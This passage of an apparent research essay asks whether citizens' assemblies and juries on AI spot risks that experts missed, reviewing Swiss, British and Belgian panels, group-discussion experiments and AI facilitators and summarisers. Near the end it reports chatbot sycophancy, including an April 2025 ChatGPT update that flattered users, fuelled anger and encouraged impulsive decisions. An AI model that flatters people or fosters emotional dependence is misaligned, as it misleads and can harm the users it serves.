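| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | No proposal that mentions bias |
| Dependency on AI | Not asked | Public education, and help for people who become dependent |
| Less human contact | Not asked | More money for sport, culture and local events |
| AI companies' use of artists' work | Not asked | Stronger copyright, and a right to refuse |

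Survey respondents could only rate the items they were given, so they had no chance to mention dependency, human contact or copyright. They may have been just as worried about these, so the last three rows don't establish that discussion added them. An open question in the survey would have shown whether respondents shared these concerns.

Comparing the survey respondents with the assembly is more useful for concerns that both groups considered. Asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The assembly made no proposal about this, although it ranked third of the six priorities, just behind ethical guidelines and transparency. The assembly did include fair access to AI, which ranked last, in one of its five issues.

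The assembly gave job losses an issue of their own, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they too gained importance. Although only about 17% of survey respondents had made unemployment a priority, it ranked fourth, so a list of the survey's top five would have included it.

Discussion may have turned members' attention towards everyday life. The task probably did too, because the organisers wanted proposals for Swiss society and politicians, and it's easier to propose a new office or a grant for sports clubs than a way to control a very powerful AI.

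The organisers' summary of the talks doesn't mention dependency, human contact or copyright, so members may well have raised all three themselves, though a speaker could have brought them up in answer to a question. Experts had already listed them by November 2025. OpenAI had warned about over-reliance in 2023, the MIT repository's category for overreliance includes weaker social ties, and artists and authors had been suing AI companies over copyright for more than two years. The Delphi panel placed the category covering dependency and the loss of human contact low for severity, so experts may have underrated those risks. The label for human work also had a precedent, because the US Authors Guild had begun certifying human-written books in January 2025.

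The organisers probably influenced one proposal. Members asked for lasting funding for AI research and gave EPFL and Apertus as examples. Apertus is an AI model that EPFL helped to build, and Salathé's introduction had covered Swiss AI projects. But the members saw little bias, and rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

Two British citizens' juries considered a much narrower question, whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The juries met in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports their answers. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, helped pay for the juries because it wanted advice for new guidance on the subject.

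Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and offered £500 each. From 451 applicants they chose 36 who roughly matched the English population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and whose views on automated decisions roughly matched those in a national survey. They excluded anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject or a special interest in it. This kept lobbyists away, but it would also have excluded a nurse who had worked with diagnostic software. According to the argument from local knowledge, such a nurse would be especially likely to notice a failure.

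Expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, presented three systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing.

The jurors then voted on which system to use in four situations.

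| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, nearly all the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. A group in Coventry wrote of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". The comparison leaves out the patients the system passes over, who might want to know why. Jurors cared more about explanations for job applicants, who could use them to do better next time, and for offenders, partly because many doubted that software could judge whether someone would reoffend.

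Experts often assume that medical AI must be explainable. Van der Veer and colleagues contrast the juries' votes with a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI. But the physicians in that survey didn't have to give up accuracy for explainability, and they might have voted much as the jurors did if they had.

The jurors voted on a trade-off between accuracy and explanation that was already in the question, so their votes didn't identify a risk that experts had missed. Jurors and doctors could agree on every fact about the three systems and still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

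Their votes do draw attention to a danger of requiring an explanation for every diagnosis. If such a law forced a hospital to replace a system that misses 5 strokes in 100 with one that misses 15, ten more strokes in every 100 would be missed. A regulator who thinks only about the dangers of unexplained decisions could underrate that harm. The harm arises only where the explainable system is less accurate, however, and van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

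The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. For the medical situations, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The votes also depended on who was on the jury. After hearing the same evidence on job applications, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B.

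The jurors' reasons are more relevant to missed risks than their votes. Some worried that doctors would lean on the software and lose their skills, and some asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. One juror in Coventry expected the kidney data to favour people who were already fairly healthy. Patients have to be well enough to receive a transplant, so the system would learn little about sicker people who might also benefit. This is one of the most precise failures these groups described, and a designer could check for it. It is still an example of a known problem, because researchers had long warned about systems that learn from unrepresentative data. A 2017 article in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, had also discussed over-reliance and the loss of doctors' skills.

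The regulator's guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, advises organisations to consider the context when deciding how to explain an AI system. The juries' votes imply something similar, although the guidance doesn't tell hospitals to do without explanations.

### Sixty Belgians and the AI Act

The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI to mark Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, when the EU was completing its AI Act. The panel discussed how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), gives its conclusions and describes its methods.

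The organisers wrote to 16,200 randomly chosen people, and 1,170 (7%) volunteered. A second draw produced a panel of 60, balanced by region, language, age, sex, education and other characteristics. The organisers included extra young people, so 38% of members were aged 16 to 24. The panel met for three weekends between February and April.

It began without a briefing on AI because the organisers feared that one would limit the discussion. Members tried 15 applications of AI, wrote down their questions and chose their own themes. Specialists then responded to what the members had said. In principle, this is the best design described here for learning what people notice unaided.

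Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, are more critical. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they conclude that it mostly built support for policies the EU had already adopted under the influence of large technology companies. Early in the discussions, the organisers gave members a list of books and films that included works by senior figures at Microsoft and the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts contributed, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a participant asked why talks on AI in warfare mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator cut the question short. The organisers also changed the mix of speakers for the last weekend because they thought members had become too critical of AI.

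The panel's nine key messages partly support this account. In several, the panel called for more investment in European AI and faster decisions, which was already EU policy. Nobody seems to have raised the low-paid work of labelling data for AI, which survey participants also rarely mention. But in two of the messages, the panel told lawmakers that they had got something wrong.

The first was about AI's use of energy, water and materials, which members thought climate targets completely overlooked. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's announcement of the results, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), wrongly says that the AI Act does not mention environmental impact. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, and it provides for technical standards on saving energy. These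 measures are modest, so the panel had reason to call for more. Researchers had been publishing estimates of the energy needed to train language models since 2019, so the risk was neglected more than it was missed.

The other message was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people. Members were surprised that the Act treated deepfakes as a low risk, and wanted them moved to the high-risk category. The Act generally requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial, and it already classes systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk. The category determines which legal duties apply, so a light duty doesn't prove that lawmakers thought deepfakes posed little danger.

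The concern also probably did not begin with the members. According to Petit and Oleart, the experts at the first weekend were mostly positive about AI, but deepfakes were a notable exception. Legal scholars had warned as early as 2018 that deepfakes could harm democracy.

Members' most unusual concern, a single line in the message on work, was that governments would raise the retirement age because AI had made work easier. None of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains covers this, although one deals with inequality and job quality in general. The concern may reflect local experience, since Belgium had already passed a law to raise its pension age from 65 to 67 in stages. The reasoning wasn't entirely new, because economists had long argued that people in less physically demanding jobs could work longer. But as a harm from AI, it is the best candidate for an unlisted risk in any of these cases.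 Confirming the risk would require a government to give AI as its reason for making people work longer.

Members also became more positive about AI. These are their average answers on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

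The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. You would expect people to leave more worried if learning about AI mainly exposed hidden dangers, although someone can learn about a particular danger and still become calmer overall. In Belgium, the change of speakers may have contributed to the shift. Neither project followed a similar group of people who didn't attend, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the discussions.

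### A council on biometrics

In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, set up a council to consider technologies that identify people by their faces, voices or fingerprints. Its report, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021), describes how 50 people, recruited for their variety of backgrounds and attitudes, spent 60 hours considering what is or isn't OK when it comes to these technologies. They started in person in Bristol and Manchester and finished online because of the pandemic. Their witnesses included police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners.

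The council asked for three things:

1. More comprehensive laws on biometric technologies
2. An independent body with the authority to oversee them
3. Minimum standards for their design and use

Specialists had already made much the same case. The Information Commissioner's Office and two other British watchdogs had said the law was out of date. In August 2020, while the council's work was under way, the Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in the rules for police use of facial recognition. Researchers had shown in 2018 that commercial software for analysing faces made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other groups. The institute, which organised the council, had itself called for a pause in the use of facial recognition in 2019, before the first meeting.

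The council therefore repeated known warnings, but the government had not acted on them and was slow to act afterwards. In 2025 the UK still had no single set of rules for biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as patchy and confused, and gave the scanning of people's faces in public without their consent as one example of harm.

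These are the clearest neglected risks in any of the four cases. The council may have been useful in other ways. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* describes how the Information Commissioner's Office went back to the council's members in November 2022 to ask what they thought of its plans for regulating biometric data.

### Which groups belong in the count?

Some events called assemblies can't show what ordinary people notice, because experts take part too. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public. One of their requests was that the UK government clarify who is legally responsible when AI contributes to a harmful medical decision. The 2019 jurors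 had asked for much the same, which suggests that officials still hadn't settled the question seven years later. But a doctor or a health official could have raised it in Edinburgh, so it can't count as a lay contribution.

Groups of volunteers who already care about AI present a similar problem. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) gives the conclusions of a group that studied AI risk for five weeks. The group cites the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Hinton had convinced some members to oppose the public release of powerful models, so the recommendations show which expert arguments persuaded them.

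These groups aren't sharply distinct from the others. The British jurors answered an advertisement, and even people chosen by lot can decline. But in these four cases the organisers balanced the final group on several characteristics, and most members had no professional or campaigning interest in AI.

The count excludes deliberative polls for a different reason. In such a poll, a sample of people answers a questionnaire, learns about the subject, discusses it and answers again. Stanford University and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held one in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants rated proposals that others had written in advance, so the results could show a change in priorities but not a risk that the proposals had left out.

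More assemblies may soon add to the evidence. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes plans for about 65 Brussels residents to discuss responsible digital technology in autumn 2026. In June, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

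### Fifteen concerns compared

The table below covers the main concerns in the four cases. "Restated" means that participants repeated a known risk without showing that experts had misjudged it or that officials had failed to act. "Unlisted" and "underrated" are provisional labels, because both also depend on later evidence. The last column gives the most plausible alternative. The table omits the jurors' preference for accuracy because the organisers set that choice.

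| Concern | Raised in | Best fit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later retirement because AI makes work easier | Belgium | Unlisted | Restated |
| Dependency on AI | Switzerland | Underrated | Restated |
| Loss of human contact | Belgium, Switzerland | Underrated | Restated |
| AI's use of energy, water and materials | Belgium | Neglected | Restated |
| Weak rules on deepfakes | Belgium | Neglected | Underrated |
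| Weak law and oversight of biometrics | Biometrics council | Neglected | None |
| No minimum standards for biometrics | Biometrics council | Neglected | Restated |
| Use of artists' work without consent | Belgium, Switzerland | Neglected | Restated |
| Unclear responsibility for AI's mistakes | Juries, Belgium | Neglected | Restated |
| Job losses and lower pay | Belgium, Switzerland | Restated | None |
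| Power of a few large companies | Belgium | Restated | Neglected |
| Loss of skills | Juries, Belgium | Restated | Underrated |
| Unrepresentative data | Juries | Restated | None |
| Cybercrime and misuse of personal data | Belgium, Switzerland | Restated | None |
| AI taking decisions in people's place | Belgium, Switzerland | Restated | None |

The officials who drafted the AI Act gave deepfakes too little weight, although academic experts had warned them. The risk counts as underrated if those officials are classed as experts, and as neglected if they are classed as the people in charge.

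The next table shows how far the totals could move if some or all of the doubtful concerns went to their alternatives.

| Category | Concerns, by best fit | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Underrated | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Neglected | 6 | 1 to 7 |
| Restated | 6 | 4 to 13 |

The ranges for neglected and restated risks are wide, mainly because it is hard to say when officials have done enough about a known problem. The totals also depend on how finely the concerns are divided. Job losses and lower pay, for example, could count as one concern or two. The number of unlisted risks is more stable, because at most one of the 15 concerns qualifies, and it comes from a single line in the Belgian report.

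## Do participants repeat what organisers and expert witnesses tell them?

Participants in these projects mostly restated known risks. Sceptics say this is because organisers control both the material participants receive and the results that are reported, so participants can only repeat what they were given. Organisers choose the question, write the information kit, pick the witnesses and, in a wiki-survey, supply the first statements. They also decide what is off topic, as when moderators removed a 2023 statement against "dabbling in AI", and they write up the results, as when experts reworked the CIMULACT visions.

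This objection also casts doubt on the negative results, because a concern that nobody had listed may have disappeared before the final report.

In *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (2008), Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, distinguishes assessments that narrow a debate to one recommendation from those that show how the answer changes with the assumptions behind it. He argues that people who want to justify a decision can frame expert analysis as easily as public participation. A minister can get a convenient answer from an assembly by choosing its question, or from a cost-benefit analysis by choosing which costs to count. Finding missed risks requires a process that opens up the debate, but an assembly that must reach a 75–80% vote eventually has to narrow it.

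Organisers can influence participants through the question, the information, the discussion and the summary, and the evidence is different for each.

### The question

Brian Wynne, who studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers, later criticised the public dialogues that governments and scientific bodies set up to win back trust. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he argues that the organisers assumed in advance what worried people. They asked about a technology's effects on health, safety and the environment, but not about why anyone was developing it or who would profit.

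When researchers asked open questions instead, people talked less about the risks that scientists had assessed than about effects nobody had predicted. They wanted officials to admit that surprises were likely, plan for them, and let the public debate the purposes behind the research. They didn't usually want to stop the technology. Closed rating can't record such answers. But a general expectation of surprises isn't a specific risk, so it would fail the three-part test even if organisers recorded it faithfully.

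Climate Assembly UK and France's Citizens' Climate Convention both worked towards a fixed emissions target, but they were structured differently. The British organisers gave experts a large part in shaping the discussions and recommendations, while the French members developed their own proposals over several rounds. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a briefing from CAST, a British centre for research on climate and society, describes the trade-off. Top-down designs can produce proposals that governments can use, but they restrict what citizens can bring. Bottom-up designs leave more room for citizens' ideas, some of which turn out to be vague or unworkable. Bottom-up designs seem better for finding risks, because a vague warning can still be worth investigating.

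### The information

The most detailed evidence on expert influence comes from the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, whose 99 members considered abortion, climate change and other subjects. Researchers applied topic modelling to more than 380,000 words from its public sessions. When experts devoted more of a talk to a topic, more of the question session that followed dealt with it. Opening speeches and other agenda items had no such effect. On climate change, members were also more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it.

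This looks like repetition, but people naturally ask speakers about what they have just said, and several experts may make the same proposal because it is a good one. The members' small-group discussions were private, so the transcripts don't include what they raised there.

Experiments have found less influence. In March 2021, 70 people in Finland met online to discuss COVID-19 restrictions. Some questioned health experts first, and others began with experts in law and social science. Neither the order nor the experts' field had a systematic effect on opinions, although with so few participants the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect.

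Nesta, a British research foundation, ran a larger test on AI in public services. *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports on 280 people who took part in 36 workshops, half of which included a Q&A with an independent AI expert. Attitudes to AI became more favourable by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without the expert, and participants' ratings of the discussion hardly differed.

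But everyone in Nesta's workshops had watched the same nine videos, which the organisers had designed to answer likely questions. The result suggests that a live expert adds little once organisers have supplied the main facts. It doesn't show how much those facts influenced participants, and Nesta didn't measure which concerns people raised.

To measure how much organisers and expert witnesses influence participants, researchers have to give different people different information. The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson did this in an experiment published in 2003. Some participants read an article that presented limits on campaign spending as a threat to free speech, and others read one that presented them as a curb on special interests. Participants' opinions tended to follow the article they had read. Discussion removed this effect in groups whose members had read different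 articles, but not in groups whose members had all read the same one.

Members of a citizens' assembly all read the same briefing kit. If Druckman and Nelson's result applies to assemblies, discussion will correct for a biased witness more easily than for a biased kit, because other witnesses can contradict a biased one.

### The discussion

In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other subjects at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Their opinions changed considerably more than those of a control group of about 800 people who stayed at home. Because the participants received briefing papers and also talked to each other, the comparison can't show whether the papers or the discussions changed their minds.

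A 2002 poll in New Haven, Connecticut, isolated the effect of discussion on participants' opinions. Half of the participants first discussed whether to expand the local airport and then whether towns should share tax revenue. The other half discussed them in the opposite order. The organisers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so each half served as a control group for the other. Discussion changed opinions substantially on tax revenue, which few people had thought about before, but only slightly on the airport, which was already controversial.

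In a 12-member citizens' jury on a rainforest road in Queensland, by contrast, jurors' opinions changed mostly while they were learning about the subject, before the formal discussion. All three projects measured opinions on known issues, and none counted the new concerns participants raised in discussion.

Experiments on groups give a reason to expect few. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member had all the facts. In others, each member had only some of the facts, and the best candidate's strengths were scattered among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see who is best until the members combine what they know.

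The same thing can happen with risks. Suppose three people must choose the safer of two AI systems for a hospital, and all faults are equally serious.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that all three people know about | 3 | 1 |
| Faults that only one person knows about | 0 | 3 (one each) |
| Faults that each person can see | 3 | 2 |
| All faults | 3 | 4 |

Each person arrives thinking that System B is safer, and the group can discover the mistake only if members share the faults that each of them alone knows about. Stasser and Titus explained why this often fails. If n people know a fact and each has a probability p of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a fact known to only one person is less likely to come up than one known to several. The same formula gives the chance that a random group includes somebody with a particular experience.

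With p = 0.3, a fault that all three people know about has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fault that only one knows about has a 30% chance. The chance that all three of System B's hidden faults come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%. The gap between shared and unshared faults grows with group size. In a group of eight, the chance that a fault everyone knows about comes up rises to 94%, while the chance for a fault only one person knows about stays at 30%.

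In the 1985 experiment, 83% of the groups with all the facts chose the best candidate, compared with fewer than a quarter of the groups with scattered facts. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups mentioned much more of the information that everybody had than of the information that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups of language-model agents make many of the same mistakes, according to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on how such agents communicate.

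These groups tend to overlook information that only one member has, and a rare risk is usually known to only one member. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery, and those who believed they had enough evidence to solve it made better use of clues that only one of them had. An assembly asked what could go wrong with AI can't expect to prove its answer, so it may do even worse than the experiments suggest.

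Silence is only one cause of the failures. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, examined how well groups could do if nothing went wrong in the discussion. Related research suggests that many would still choose badly, because people judge new facts in the light of the option they already prefer. This matters less for listing risks than for choosing between options, because a nurse's warning can go on the list without persuading the rest of the table, as long as somebody writes it down.

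### AI as a facilitator

A good facilitator might get quiet members to share what they know. Two recent experiments tested whether a language model could do this in online groups with hidden profiles. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked groups to choose a host city for a sporting event. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked groups to choose a candidate for a university job. The AI did not have the right answer in either experiment.

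| | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it | Only when it judged that a message would help |
| Main tasks | Encourage everyone to speak, and keep track of pros and cons | Summarise, nudge quiet members, and argue for alternatives to an early favourite |
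| Information shared | More than without a facilitator | More about the best candidate, if the AI addressed the whole group |
| Correct decisions | No significant change | 57%, up from 33% |

Some groups in the 2025 experiment had a human facilitator, who didn't significantly improve decisions either, but these facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The arguments for alternatives are a plausible explanation, because *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of management teams, found that appointing a devil's advocate led to better decisions, but also to more personal conflict.

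In a 2026 study, groups still failed to mention, on average, more than 60% of the facts that only one member knew. Each group had six such facts about the best candidate. Groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of them on average, and groups that shared an AI facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with an AI facilitator also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. That helps when the group must pick one candidate, but it could be a drawback when one member knows something the others don't.

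### The summary

Ideas that make it through the discussion can still be left out of the report. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, measured this at a three-day sustainability assembly of 19 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Everyone wore a microphone, and a language model found 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed 16, each with at least 80% of the vote.

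The researchers then examined the 100 suggestions that were least like any recommendation. They judged 13 to be distinct, workable ideas that the students had overlooked. Most of the others were general priorities or overlapped with existing recommendations, and the researchers saw their absence as a sign that the discussion was working. The researchers had also organised the assembly, and another team might have counted more or fewer than 13. Still, the method can show where an idea first appeared and where it was lost.

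Organisers increasingly use AI to write summaries. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each participant writes an opinion.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
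3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

In the original tests, just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups also ended less divided. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and that the revised statements gave them more weight than that.

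*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the voting rule can let a slight majority override everyone else, and proposes rules that guarantee minorities some influence. These findings are compatible, since a system can treat minorities fairly on average and still ignore them in a particular group. But even proportional influence wouldn't preserve a risk that only one participant noticed, because that person would have a fifth of the influence in a group of five and 0.1% in a group of a thousand. A statement of the group's shared views is therefore the wrong place to look for such a risk.

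Ordinary AI summaries also favour common opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on Americans' written answers to questions about policy and technology. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 answers each and identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from most Americans' and by using software to find unusual answers. The table shows how much worse the summaries represented minority opinions than other opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

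| Question | People who thought they were in a minority | Answers that software found unusual |
|---|---|---|
| US tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| How AI changes life | About 0.02 | 0.04 |

For answers picked at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. The gaps are small, and the scores came from a model that was trained to imitate human raters but correlated only moderately with them (about 0.48). The summarising models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

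The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%. Most people with unusual answers didn't know their answers were unusual, so organisers can't rely on participants to point out their original ideas. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) accepts that neglect of minorities is a problem. It adds that the order of the answers affects the summary, but the current version of the 2025 study found no meaningful effect of order.

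Leaving people out of a summary seems to be a bigger problem than misquoting them. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that differences between parties in AI summaries of parliamentary debates came mainly from omissions. Summarising in stages reduced the advantage some speakers got from their position in the debate. If organisers have kept a full list of concerns, they can check the summary against it for omissions.

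### Do the usual safeguards work?

Organisers have four main answers to the criticism that participants only repeat what they hear: balanced witnesses, witnesses that participants choose, private lists of concerns, and minority reports.

Druckman and Nelson's experiment supports balancing witnesses, since exposure to both sides removed the effect of a one-sided article. But organisers often neglect this balance. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022) reviewed 23 mini-publics and found that organisers paid much less attention to diversity among witnesses than among members. Even when a panel is balanced, members may engage less with some witnesses. In Ireland, members' questions followed the topics of female experts less closely than those of male experts. A balanced panel may also miss risks that aren't already listed, because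 witnesses who disagree about a known risk may all overlook the same unlisted one.

Letting participants call their own witnesses should make them less likely to repeat what they are told, because they can follow up a worry that the organisers hadn't considered. Danish consensus panels helped to choose their experts, but no experiment seems to have compared such panels with ones that had no say. Participants also can't ask for a kind of expert they don't know exists.

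The evidence is strongest for having participants write their own lists in private. In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups brainstorming together with the same number of people working alone. In 18 of them, the people working alone produced more ideas in total. One reason is that group members have to take turns speaking, and they forget or drop ideas while they wait. Lists that people write before any briefing also can't include ideas from the kit or the witnesses, although they can include ideas from the news.

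A minority report preserves concerns that didn't win enough votes, but it would have saved the 13 ideas lost at the student assembly only if somebody had noticed they were missing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest publishing information about leftover ideas alongside the recommendations, which would better preserve a risk that one person mentioned once. It is unclear whether officials would read such a list.

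### How to separate participants' concerns from supplied ones

An experiment could combine these safeguards with control groups. The organisers would first ask everyone to write down privately what worries them about a particular use of AI, including the people who build or run it. The invitation should say as little as possible about the subject, and nobody should get a reading list like the Belgian panel's until they have finished writing.

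On the same day, the organisers would save copies of lists from several kinds of experts, such as developers, risk researchers and people who work where the system will be used. They would then randomly assign participants to four conditions.

| Condition | Briefing and witnesses | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

Afterwards everyone would write a second private list. The first condition would show how many new concerns come from having more time to think. The second would add the effect of information, and the third the effect of discussion. To be fair, the organisers should compare the combined lists of eight people who worked alone with the lists from a discussion group of eight. If the argument from diversity is right, the discussion groups should produce concerns that the combined lists lack.

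The organisers should write two versions of the briefing, each leaving out a known risk that the other includes. Suppose only one version mentions emotional dependence on chatbots. If 60% of the groups that read that version raise the risk, and 20% of the other groups do, then the briefing accounts for about two-thirds of the times it came up in the first set, since (60 − 20) / 60 = 0.67. The organisers would need about 23 discussion groups for each version, or 46 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Nesta ran 36 workshops, so this part of the experiment wouldn't be unusually large.

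With participants' consent, the organisers would record every discussion and note who first mentioned each concern and what that person had read or heard by then. Judges would compare each concern with the saved expert lists without knowing which condition it came from. The final report would include every distinct concern and the number of people who raised it, including concerns raised by only one person. Participants would check the report before publication so that they could restore any concern that had been left out.

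## Did the concerns that the public raised prove right?

The third condition of the test for a missed risk is that the concern was right. Recording who first mentioned a concern would show where it came from, but not whether it meets this condition. Novelty isn't enough either, because a long list of new concerns nearly always includes something that later happens. Suppose a group names 200 dangers, each with an independent 2% chance of coming true within ten years. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and anyone who quotes only that one can make the group look far-sighted.

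Vague warnings are even harder to prove wrong. "Criminals will misuse AI" was already true when most of these groups met, so nothing could have disproved it. To be worth scoring, a warning has to be specific enough to turn out false, with details of who will suffer what harm, roughly how often, and by when. For example, "By 2030, one patient in ten at this hospital will refuse a scan because software reads it" is much easier to disprove than "AI will damage trust in medicine."

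### Hits, misses and false alarms

A fair score also counts the warnings that came to nothing and the harms that nobody in the group mentioned.

| | The harm has happened | The harm hasn't happened |
|---|---|---|
| The public raised it | Hit | False alarm so far |
| The public didn't raise it | Miss | Nothing to count |

Suppose an assembly gives 20 specific warnings and 8 come true, while 24 other serious harms occur that its members never mentioned. Then 8/20 = 40% of the warnings were right, but the members foresaw only 8/(8 + 24) = 25% of the harms. Experts' warnings should be scored the same way. The MIT repository's 1,725 risks cover almost anything that could go wrong, so the researchers who identified them will have missed few harms but may have raised a great many false alarms.

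Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether the concerns raised in a public process on AI proved right, and participants rarely gave dates or amounts. But three concerns have been around long enough to judge: dependence on chatbots, the costs of data centres, and election deepfakes.

### Dependence on chatbots

In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum warned that even brief contact with a simple program could give ordinary people delusions about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skills in 1983, pointing out that people who supervise an automated factory get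 too little practice to take over when the automation fails.

Experts had identified both dangers by the end of 2022. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned that people who think of a language model as human may rely on it too much. A year later, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a failure called sycophancy.

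The first widely reported death also came before the public was consulted. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, which his widow blamed. The American risk assembly met that June. Its participants ranked over-reliance on chatbots first, but attachment to them 132nd out of 136.

Emotional dependence turned out to be the more urgent problem for OpenAI. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and named emotional over-reliance as one of the safety concerns. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time (quoted in Constellation Research,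 *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*).

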